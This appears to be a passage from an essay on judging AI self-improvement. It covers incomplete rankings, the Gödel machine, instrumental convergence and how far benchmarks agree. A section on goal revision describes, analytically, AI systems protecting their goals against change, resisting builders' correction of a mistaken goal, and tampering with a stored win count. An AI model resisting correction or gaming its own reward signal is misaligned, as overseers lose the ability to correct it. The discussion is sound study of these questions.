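The method ranks more pairs than dominance does. A system that scored 95 in mathematics and 59 in advice wouldn't dominate A+, because it would be one point worse at advice. But everyone in the group would prefer it, because its total is higher whenever mathematics has a weight above 0.2. An engineer needs to check only the two ends of the range of weights, because the gap between two totals changes at a constant rate as the weight changes. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the method, because the theorem is about rules that must rank every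 pair, and this method may leave some unranked.

The intersection method can also help when the results of a change are uncertain. Suppose one training run will produce A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. Another will produce B with one extra point in mathematics if the coin lands heads and A+ if it lands tails. The two results are unranked however the coin lands, but the second run's result is certain to include an extra point. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing the first run would be irrational. If we average the two possible results of each run, the first run's total is 75 at every weight and the second's is 75 + *w*. The second run is therefore better by the intersection method.

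Sen, whose own interest was in justice, writes that the economist Adam Smith and the early feminist Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about the ideal society but could agree that abolishing slavery would make their own society better. Similarly, engineers can agree to replace A with A+ without agreeing on how much mathematics matters.

The method treats every weight in the range equally, but somebody has to choose the range. If it includes every weight above 0 and below 1, the method ranks only the pairs that dominance ranks. If it contains a single weight, the method ranks every pair. With a range from 0.3 to 0.45, B is better than A+. Someone who gives mathematics a weight of 0.1 would prefer A+ to the system that scores 95 and 59. An engineer who sets the lower limit at 0.3 has decided to ignore that person, which is a partisan value choice if the person is informed and reasonable.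 The limits also depend on the units of the tests. If we double every advice score, A+ and B tie at a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.49.

### How a loop can end up worse

Sen argues that a reasonable person only needs to choose a maximal option, meaning one that no available option is better than. It doesn't have to be the best. When A+ and B are the only candidates, both are maximal, so a research loop may keep either.

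A loop that accepts any successor that isn't worse than the current version can still end up with a worse system. Suppose it starts with A+. B isn't worse than A+, so the loop replaces A+ with B. Then someone proposes A, which isn't worse than B, so the loop replaces B with A. After these two permissible changes, the system is one point worse at mathematics and no better at giving advice.

The loss can be much larger than one point. The following table starts from A+, which scores 91 and 60, and uses the same range of weights. At one end of the range, each successor has a higher total than the version it replaces, so it isn't worse by the intersection method.

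| Successor's scores (mathematics, advice) | Weight of mathematics at which it wins | Its total | Total of the version it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90 | 0.3 | 81.0 | 69.3 |
| 73, 60 | 0.7 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| 60, 66 | 0.3 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| 63, 60 | 0.7 | 62.1 | 61.8 |

The original parent scored 60 on both tests. After four changes, the system scores only 63 in mathematics and is no better at advice, even though nobody approved a change for the worse.

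The mistake is to treat "not worse" as "at least as good". The last version can be worse than the first even if no version is worse than the one before it, which couldn't happen if each were at least as good as the one before. The philosopher Brian Hedden finds the same mistake in many famous statements of the Pareto principle, which is dominance applied to people. If we replace "at least as good" in the principle with "not worse" and some options are on a par, the principle can rank options in a circle, each better than the one before.

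### Comparing with every earlier version

One remedy is to accept a successor only if it is better than the current version. Each version is then better than all its ancestors, but the loop will reject many useful changes. If the loop starts with A+, it can never move to B, even if B would have been much easier to improve.

A less strict remedy is to reject any successor that is worse than some earlier version. The loop may still go from A+ to B, but it can't then go to A, because A is worse than A+. In the table, it would stop at B, because the system that scores 73 and 60 is worse than A+. The loop doesn't need to compare new candidates with rejected ones, since any candidate worse than a rejected one is also worse than the earlier version that caused the rejection.

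This remedy also helps when measurements are imprecise. Suppose the tests can't detect a loss of less than two points, and each new version is one point worse at mathematics than the last. A loop that compares each candidate only with the previous version will never detect the decline, but one that compares it with every earlier version will detect it by the second or third change.

But it doesn't guarantee progress. A loop could move from A+ to B and then to a system that scores 75 on both tests, which isn't worse than either of them. The loop could keep making changes like these for a long time without improving on A+.

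The remedy also makes a decision depend on history. Suppose two loops both have B and are considering A. The one that started from A+ has to reject A, while the one that started from the parent may accept it. If the first loop has deleted A+, rejecting A could be a mistake. At a weight of 0.7, A+ totals 81.7, B totals 69 and A totals 81, so switching to A would recover nearly everything the loop lost by switching to B. The remedy makes much more sense if the loop has kept A+, perhaps in an archive of past versions, because it can then go back to A+.

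### Money pumps

Philosophers and economists have long studied similar sequences of trades. In the classic case, a person prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Starting with X, they will pay a little to swap it for Y, then to swap Y for Z, and then to get X back. A trader could repeat these swaps until the person had no money left, which is why such a person is called a money pump. Many philosophers conclude that preferences shouldn't form a cycle.

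People with incomplete preferences face a weaker version of the money pump. Andersson and Herlitz describe someone who thinks a pear is better than an orange but can't rank an apple against either. Offered the pear or the apple, this person may take the apple, swap it for the orange, and then pay to exchange the orange for the pear, which was free at the start. A loop does the same with computing time when it goes from A+ to B to A and then trains further to recover the lost point. This pump is weaker because the person could have refused the first two trades, whereas the person in the classic case wants to make every trade.

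The philosopher Edward McClennen replied that a rational person can avoid this without ranking everything, by making a plan and sticking to it, so that someone who has given up the pear for the apple doesn't then accept the orange. Others recommend looking ahead to the trades one expects and working backwards from them. Andersson and Herlitz find problems with both replies. It isn't obvious why a person shouldn't revise a plan when neither option is worse, and looking ahead can rule out an option even when no other option is better. Looking ahead is also of little use to a loop that has no information about which candidates will come next. Such a loop can much more easily keep a record of its past versions.

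Broome tells a similar story about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose that he turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain on Monday and accepts a more dangerous one on Tuesday. He ends up with a worse option than the one he turned down. Broome thinks that vagueness explains what went wrong. On every sharpening of "better", at least one of the student's two choices was a mistake, although there may be no answer to which. The loop's changes fit this account well. No single weight for mathematics supports both of them, because B beats A+ only if the weight is below 0.49, and A beats B only if it is above 0.5.

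Chang disagrees. In her example, someone chooses interior design over banking and later switches to a banking job identical to the original one but without the bonus. Chang doesn't think this person has necessarily made a mistake, because people need to be free to change the direction of their lives, even if they sometimes lose something by it. That is sensible for careers, but it is a poor defence of a research loop. The designer usually can't get the original job offer back, and she may have learned something about what she wants. A loop that alternates between A and B gives no new information about what its builders want, and if they do change their minds about B, they would do better to restore A+ than to accept A.

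Chang also thinks people can give themselves new reasons by committing to something. A laboratory that kept A+ might commit itself to mathematics, which would give it a reason to refuse B. That would prevent the loss, but it would in effect narrow the laboratory's range of weights to those that favour mathematics.

### Does having to choose reveal a ranking?

One could object that a loop with room for only one system has to keep one of the two, and that whichever it keeps is the one it ranks higher. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices in this way.

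Sen answers with the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. The ass should have eaten either one, and doing so wouldn't have shown that it thought that haystack was at least as good as the other. He also imagines a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from murdering a thousand people, but can't do both. The man has to act even if he can't rank the two choices. He may not have finished thinking the matter through, which Sen calls tentative incompleteness, or he may have finished and concluded that neither choice is at least as good as the other, which Sen calls assertive incompleteness.

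The loop from A+ to B to A is a further reason to doubt that choices always reveal a ranking. If keeping B showed that B was at least as good as A+, and keeping A showed that A was at least as good as B, then A would be at least as good as A+. But the loop's evaluator ranks A+ above A.

Builders could give the loop a fixed rule for settling unranked pairs, but some rules are worse than none. Suppose the loop keeps the cheaper system in any unranked pair, and that A costs $1 per task, B costs $2 and A+ costs $3. B then replaces A+ because it is cheaper, A replaces B because it is cheaper, and A+ replaces A because it is better. The loop can repeat this cycle forever. Andersson and Herlitz show the same cycle with fruit, using a rule that picks the lighter fruit when neither is better. They add that this kind of rule can make a choice depend on an option that isn't chosen. If all three are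 available, the loop rules out A because A+ is better, then chooses B over A+ because B is cheaper. If A+ isn't available, it chooses A over B.

Using a single weight from within the range, such as 0.5, avoids the circle. Any system that wins at every weight in the range also wins at 0.5, so the second test never conflicts with the first. The builders may have chosen 0.5 only to have some way to decide, but B's supporters will still see the loop keep A+, because it leads B by half a point at that weight.

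### Better in what respect?

Chang insists that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. Mozart may be better than Michelangelo at chess, at spelling or in creativity, and the comparison is incomplete until we say which. The covering consideration also has to apply to both things being compared, so it makes no sense to ask whether the colour blue tastes better than the number four.

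This leads to an objection to the small-improvement argument. A+ is plainly better than B at proving theorems, and B is plainly better at giving advice. Perhaps they seem incommensurable only because nobody has said what they are being compared on, and once someone did, we could say which is better.

Chang answers that a covering consideration can be broad. "Goodness as a career" may be just a name for a list that includes pay, interesting work and time for one's family. "General intelligence" could similarly be a name for ability in mathematics and in giving advice. Whether A+ is better than B would then be a complete question. But a list of what matters doesn't include how much each item matters, so A+ and B may still be incommensurable.

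A narrower covering consideration often settles which system is better, as it would for a firm that only checks proofs. But suppose a school wants a system that can teach algebra and also talk to pupils who are thinking of dropping out. Its teachers might agree on this purpose and still be unable to say whether A+ or B would serve it better.

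## Improvement relative to a stated goal

The school's teachers could choose between A+ and B if they stated their purpose more exactly. Suppose they decided that two points of advice were worth three points of mathematics, which gives mathematics a weight of 0.4. B would then score 78 and A+ would score 72.4, so B would be better for the school, and the teachers wouldn't need to know which system was more intelligent in general. Perhaps a self-improving system doesn't need that answer either. It needs a goal, and a change is an improvement if it serves that goal better.

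Bennett likewise holds that whoever builds an AI for a purpose decides whether it has fulfilled that purpose, so the same program can succeed for one builder and fail for another.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work used formulas that refer to themselves.

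The program starts with one part that acts in the environment, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing the hardware, its own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives a number to each situation the machine could be in. A typical one is

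u(s, Env) = E_μ[ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], summed over every step τ from now to T.

Here s is the state of the machine, including its code, and Env is the state of the environment. The reward at step τ is r(τ), and the machine runs until time T. E_μ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might respond. The utility is therefore the expected total reward from now until T, and a long search for proofs lowers it by using up time.

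The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher prior probability, which are generally the shorter ones. In round *i*, it runs every program whose probability is at least 2^(−*i*), and the number of steps each one gets is its probability times 2^*i*. A program with a probability of 1/8 first runs in round three, for one step, then runs for two steps in round four and four in round five.

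The machine searches until it finds a proof that switching to a particular new program now has higher utility than leaving its code alone, and then it switches. Leaving the code alone includes searching further and making any better change later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. One rewrite would double that rate but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 200. If the axioms imply that ten more hours of searching will yield a rewrite that triples the rate, waiting is worth 10 + 90 × 3 = 280, so the machine keeps searching.

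Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the Gödel machine makes to itself is globally optimal relative to its stated goal, provided its axioms are consistent. But the machine has to ignore every useful change that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and many other proofs would take too long to find. Engineers usually accept a change on much weaker evidence, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving that they are useful.

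### What the utility function decides

The machine follows the same rule whatever its goal. *2006* (2007), an overview of the history and prospects of AI, describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". In Schmidhuber's examples, machines get more reward for finding a shorter route through a network, settling a mathematical conjecture sooner, or, in a robot's case, staying in operation between gasoline depots. A user could also replace expected reward with worst-case reward.

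A Gödel machine choosing between A and B will pick A if its utility function gives mathematics a weight of 0.6, and B if the weight is 0.4. Someone who prefers B could check the proof from the machine with the 0.6 weight and find no mistake, because it proves only that A is better by that utility function. They would object to the weight instead. The rule for choosing is therefore neutral, and any partisan value choice is in the utility function.

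Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed rule, under which the machine may switch if it proves that the change won't make things worse. If B can't be ranked against either A+ or A, a loop that accepted anything "not worse" could move from A+ to B and then to A, which is worse than A+. The Gödel machine avoids this because its utility function gives every option a single number, so anything that isn't worse is at least as good. But somebody has to supply those numbers, even for options they may have been unable to rank against each other.

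If the goal covers both mathematics and advice, requiring proof could favour mathematics over advice, as automatically marked tests do. Supporters of A and of B could agree that this bias makes the machine worse at serving its stated goal, so it isn't a value choice.

Serving a goal better doesn't always require more intelligence. Schmidhuber mentions environments where repeating one action as fast as possible earns the most reward. A Gödel machine there might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. This is an improvement by its own utility function, but few people would call the result a better general intelligence. A self-improvement loop can therefore use a stated goal to choose which successor to keep without establishing which is more intelligent in general.

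### Means that help with almost any goal

Some changes might be improvements under nearly every utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that more efficient algorithms or faster learning would improve a system's performance from then on, whatever its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that an efficiency gain takes resources once but benefits the system for the rest of its life, so it is worth making early.

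In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls such means convergent instrumental values, because they raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His examples include better reasoning and algorithms that run faster on the same hardware. He also notes that in standard models of decision-making, information never has negative value. Someone who learns tomorrow's weather for free can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

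If this is right, a research loop could count greater speed, more memory and more accurate prediction as neutral improvements. A version of A that gives the same answers in half the time is better for the proof-checking firm and anyone else who uses A. In a similar example from Schmidhuber, the machine could easily prove, without calculating the exact utility, that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher was worthwhile.

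These are cases of dominance, however, and they depend on the agent giving up little or nothing for the gain. Bostrom says that an agent's goals and situation determine which cognitive abilities are useful to it, and that it might prefer less intelligence if intelligence uses a lot of resources. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may likewise have little use for knowledge of its own.

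The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow draws a related distinction, between what would be useful to have and what is worth trying to get, in a draft paper on instrumental convergence. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but it doesn't follow that most people should try to become one, since the attempt takes years and usually fails. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be wrong to start by improving its own mind, because you would have to wait longer for the milk.

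Suppose the engineers who built A and B had 100 hours to train the parent, which scored 60 on both tests. Spending *h* hours on an ability adds 3√*h* points to its score, so 9 hours add 9 points, 36 hours add 18 and 100 hours add 30. Spending all 100 hours on mathematics produces A, and spending them all on advice produces B. By Omohundro's "resource balance principle", the best division is one where an extra hour is worth the same on either ability, since otherwise the engineers could gain by moving hours from one to the other.

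| Weight of mathematics | Hours on mathematics | Hours on advice | Resulting scores (mathematics, advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 90 | 69.5, 88.5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 81.2, 81.2 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 10 | 88.5, 69.5 |

Each division of hours is best for its own goal, and none of the three systems dominates another. With another 20 hours, the engineers could raise both scores whatever their weighting, but they would still disagree about how to divide the hours.

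The same problem arises when choosing between two all-purpose means. If the budget covers a faster processor or more memory, but not both, the proof-checking firm may want the processor to search through more proofs, while the debt-advice service may want the memory to keep track of its clients. Either purchase would help both organisations, but that doesn't settle which to buy. A single agent with several goals faces the same difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps with one goal needn't help with an agent's goals taken together.

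Gallow also tested the idea more formally, by asking which choices would be rational for a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. Gallow still found a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards improving one's own mind. This counts against the claim that self-improvement is useful for nearly every conceivable goal. It matters less to engineers, because they don't choose goals at random and almost anything people want from an AI system would benefit from an increase in speed that had no drawbacks.

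### Rawls's primary goods

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wanted to compare how well off citizens were without relying on any one idea of a good life, so he proposed a list of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. These goods include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls also mentioned natural primary goods, such as health, imagination and intelligence.

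Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods don't serve all plans of life equally well. Money and personal freedom are more useful to someone who wants to build a career than to someone who thinks people can live well only in a close community with shared customs. Rawls could reply that nobody has to use a liberty or keep an income they don't want. That works for a hermit, but a woman who wants to live in a village where everyone keeps the Sabbath can't bring this about by giving up her own freedom to work that day, because it also depends on whether her neighbours choose to work.

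Sen added that people get different results from the same goods. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than other people to get around. Rawls also needed a way to weigh one good against another. He gave basic liberties priority over wealth, which avoids only some of the weighing, and someone who cared more about wealth could dispute that priority.

Speed, memory and accurate prediction raise all three problems for AI systems. They help some goals more than others, different systems use them differently, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Rawls later presented primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than as means to every possible plan. This is a reasonable basis for a constitution if citizens accept that ideal, but the people arguing about A and B share no comparable ideal.

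### Is general intelligence useful everywhere?

Rawls counted intelligence among the things everyone has reason to want. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that the value of intelligence depends on the situation, and that evolution gives little reason to assume this value is high. Klotz treats "intelligent" as a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates how a system behaves in a particular context. He judges the value of general intelligence by how long species last.

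Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid wiped out most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to have small bodies, broad diets and places to shelter. Mammals' brains grew afterwards, as mammals moved into habitats the dinosaurs had left empty. Klotz also cites a study in which birds with relatively large brains were less likely to die, and another in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. Larger brains can therefore help individuals survive but make their species more likely to die out. Humans are also the only species to have invented ways to destroy itself, such as nuclear weapons.

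The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it compares a group of related species with a single species. Klotz acknowledges that the evidence is only suggestive and that a species' success can be measured in other ways. He prefers persistence partly because it doesn't favour clever species, but choosing it still requires a judgement about what matters. Plants do best by total mass, and people do extremely well by range of habitats. His evidence therefore better supports the claim that the value of intelligence depends on a goal and a situation than his suggestion that intelligence may do more harm than good.

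### Speaking only of named abilities

If the value of general intelligence depends so much on the goal, researchers could name the abilities they want instead of using the term. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful in the early 2000s, when AI programs could each do one thing, such as reading postcodes, because it pointed towards something much more capable. Now that systems meet some definitions of AGI but not others, Toner recommends naming specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, adapts as well as people do, or no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

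AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* also argues that if a company announced it had built AGI, the announcement would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. That is mostly right, although under the old contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, such an announcement could have ended Microsoft's access to some research.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn of "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They argue that a better definition would not make AGI a suitable goal, because researchers usually want AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals, and because the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

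Naming abilities would remove much of the confusion, but it wouldn't determine how much each ability matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recommend sharing computing power more evenly among different goals, but any division gives some goals more weight than others. They add that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. People who agree on that goal can still disagree about whether A or B would benefit human beings more.

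Toner's milestone of fully automated AI research has a similar problem. It is a single ability, but that ability is making better AI systems, so someone still has to say what makes a system better. A loop working towards this milestone could produce both A and B, and choosing between them would require a further goal.

### When a system can revise its own goal

A stated goal is a useful standard only if it stays the same while people judge the change. Suppose a system with A's scores has a goal that gives mathematics a weight of 0.7, so its total is 81. It then loses 30 points in mathematics, which returns it to the parent's scores, and at the same time replaces its goal with "score exactly 60 on both tests". It now meets its new goal perfectly. If a system can choose a new goal to fit each change, any change can count as an improvement.

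Something similar could happen with a more ordinary goal. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that stores the number of games it has won. If its utility function increases with that stored number, the robot can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. Designers can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of games actually won.

Schmidhuber's rule blocks the change from 81 to 60, because a Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function only if the old one ranks the result higher. Omohundro and Bostrom think that a sufficiently rational system would protect its goal even without such a rule. The chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because the change would lead it to play less chess. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a similar case in which a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, so it has a reason to stop anyone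 from changing that goal. Gallow found a bias towards keeping one's desires, which gives this argument some formal support.

An agent can sometimes serve its goals by changing them. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing it changes the agent's goal to pressing the right button, and pressing the right button changes the goal back. Bostrom gives a more realistic case: an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals.

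In both cases the change is an improvement by the standard of the old goal, but it may cause trouble later. Bostrom and Omohundro both mention that a system could save storage by deleting part of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use. Suppose the system at the proof-checking firm deletes the part about advice because nobody asks for any. A year later the firm starts advising clients, and the system gives up its remaining skill at advice for a small gain in mathematics. This is an improvement relative to its current goal, but it would have been a serious loss relative to its original one.

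Goal protection also depends on how an agent judges the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function. Suppose an agent expects to score 75 out of 100 on its current goal, but could adopt an easier goal on which it would always score 100. It will switch if it judges each future by the goal it would have then. It may also switch by accident if it doesn't realise that a change in its code will affect its goal.

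An agent also needs a definite goal before it can protect one. Omohundro says designers may leave a system's first goals implicit in an algorithm, but he expects a capable system to work out what they are. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what they value. People can also choose to change their values. Someone who decides to have a child may not care much for children yet, but expects to love this one for its own sake.

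Protecting a goal perfectly would also preserve any mistakes in it. The builders might give mathematics a weight of 0.7 and then decide, after talking to the system's users, that it should have been 0.3. Replacing A with B lowers the total from 81 to 69 under the old goal but raises it from 69 to 81 under the new one. A system that protects the old goal will resist the correction, and any argument from the old goal that the correction is wrong assumes that 0.7 was right.

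Builders can deal with part of this by keeping the goal outside the system and rescoring every saved version whenever they revise the goal. They could then say, for example, that version B is better than version A by the new goal but worse by the old one. To show that the new goal is an improvement, they would need some other standard, such as their users' needs or their own view of what matters most.

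## How far benchmarks agree on which model is better, and by how much

Changing the weight of mathematics from 0.7 to 0.3 matters only if a different system then ranks first. If every test ranked systems in the same order, every weighting would too, so builders could use any weight. Researchers can check how closely real tests agree because laboratories and outside testers have published many benchmark scores.

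### The general factor

Psychologists have asked the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

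To find this dimension, researchers rescale the tests so that scores on each are equally spread out. They then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across test-takers, called the first principal component. Its share of the total variation shows how well you could reconstruct all the scores from that one number. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For four tests, that is 25% if they are uncorrelated and 92.5% if every pair correlates at 0.9. Factor analysis is similar, but it tries to exclude variation specific to a single test. The main dimension it finds is called the general factor.

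A large general factor needn't have a single cause. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson argued that tests will also correlate if each draws on many separate processes and shares some of them with other tests. A general factor in AI benchmarks would therefore show that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but it wouldn't explain why they do.

### How strongly AI benchmarks agree

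Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts the order of models on a coding test almost as well as another coding test does. Some of these correlations rest on very few models, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included.

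Larger samples give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variation in scores. Every benchmark correlated with that factor at more than 0.76. They then gave ten models versions of three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, in which a model picks the picture missing from a pattern, hardly correlated with the standard average (0.09). With so few models, that low correlation could be due to chance, or the benchmarks in common use may agree partly because they test similar things.

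*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same public leaderboard, which the company Artificial Analysis runs. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or jobs that require software tools. Only 96 configurations had a score on all 12. Among those, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

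Zhu tested whether the four economic benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses in two standard ways, with opposite results. The first method counts the factors that explain more variation than they would in random data. There was only one, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. The second method predicts each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a plain average of the other eleven predicted 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted 81%. The three factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better than the average did.

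These results are compatible, because with only 96 configurations a second dimension can be too small to distinguish from noise and still slightly improve a prediction. The improvement reversed when Zhu used prediction methods built from decision trees, although those fitted the economic scores less well. On this evidence, a single number captures most but not all of the differences between models on a leaderboard.

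### How often two totals disagree

Suppose two developers each rank models by total score on five tests, with no test in common. If every pair of the ten tests has correlation *r*, the two totals have correlation 5*r*/(1 + 4*r*). If scores are also normally distributed, two totals with correlation ρ will rank a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders with probability arccos(ρ)/π.

| Correlation between any two tests | Pairs that two single tests order oppositely | Correlation between two five-test totals | Pairs that the two totals order oppositely |
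|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.68 | 26% |

Totals agree better than single tests because the tests' peculiarities partly cancel out. If any two tests have a correlation of 0.7 and each total combines fifty tests, the developers would disagree about only 4% of pairs of models. Someone who believes in a neutral measure of general intelligence could find this encouraging, since it suggests that with enough tests, the choice of tests hardly matters.

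But the peculiarities of individual tests cancel out in a total only if they are unrelated to one another. Suppose one developer uses five mathematics tests and another uses five advice tests, and that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. The two totals then correlate at only 0.36, and the developers disagree on which model is better in 38% of pairs. Giving each developer fifty tests leaves that figure at 38%, because extra mathematics tests only measure mathematics more precisely.

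The percentages also average over easy and hard comparisons. In the top row of the table, the totals correlate at 0.92. At that correlation, a model that leads another by one standard deviation on one total will trail it on the other only about 5% of the time. If it leads by a tenth of a standard deviation, it will trail about 43% of the time, which is close to chance. A research loop that makes small changes almost always compares models this close.

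### Closely matched models

Two tests can correlate highly across many models but disagree sharply about the newest ones. Suppose the parent of A and B scored 60 on both tests, and its three predecessors scored 0, 20 and 40 on both. Across all six systems, mathematics and advice scores correlate at 0.83. Across the parent, A and B alone, the correlation is −0.5. Including the predecessors raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between A and B.

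The same thing happens, less dramatically, whenever researchers look at a narrower range of models. If 70% of the variation in each test's scores comes from general ability and 30% from factors specific to that test, the tests correlate at 0.7. In a group of models whose general ability is only 43% as spread out, but whose test-specific variation is unchanged, the correlation is 0.3. Leading models released within a few months of each other are likely to be such a group, so the bottom row of the table may describe them better than the top row.

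Epoch AI warns that the wide range of models it compares can inflate its correlations. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the main factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no fall. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models and concluded that the dominant factor in their scores was largely a stand-in for model size.

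The general factor still reflects real differences between models. Newer and larger models are better at most things, and Zhu points out that adjusting for date removes real progress. But knowing that this month's models are all better than GPT-2 is little help to a buyer choosing between them, or to a loop choosing between two successors.

Krakauer tried to see how the general factor had changed by analysing four benchmarks separately for successive periods.

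| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer connects the fall from 92% to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is plausible because these models improved most at mathematics and hard science questions. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and replacing one of them could change it a lot. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component's share stayed above 90%. In a slightly different set of five benchmarks and 19 models, removing the trend over time reduced that share from 90% to 77%, which still leaves a strong general factor.

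After removing the general factor from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24 and that seven were negative, and took this as a sign of specialisation. The average is weak evidence for that, because removing the factor would produce a similar average anyway. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's adjusted scores then sum to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions, and simple arithmetic problems with writing code.

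The best evidence about closely matched models comes from *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and also found a strong general factor. Ranking the models by this factor instead of the leaderboard's average changed the order of about 17% of pairs. Around 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues attribute the changes at the top to noise in the leaderboard, such as differences in how contributors prepared their models. Whatever the cause, a developer who wanted the single best model would probably have picked a different one from each list.

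### Why the scores rise together

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounted for only about half the variation in scores. The analysis covered a broader set of benchmarks, and Epoch had to fill in many missing scores. The second component was barely large enough to distinguish from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

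Claudiness resembles the difference between A and B, but it appears in real models. Two models with the same general score can differ in it, and someone who wants an agent to operate a computer has reason to prefer a different model from someone who wants proofs. It also fits Anthropic's goal at the time of making models that were good at agentic coding.

Epoch AI uses Claudiness to distinguish between two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because a company that concentrated on agents didn't get outstanding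 mathematical ability as a by-product.

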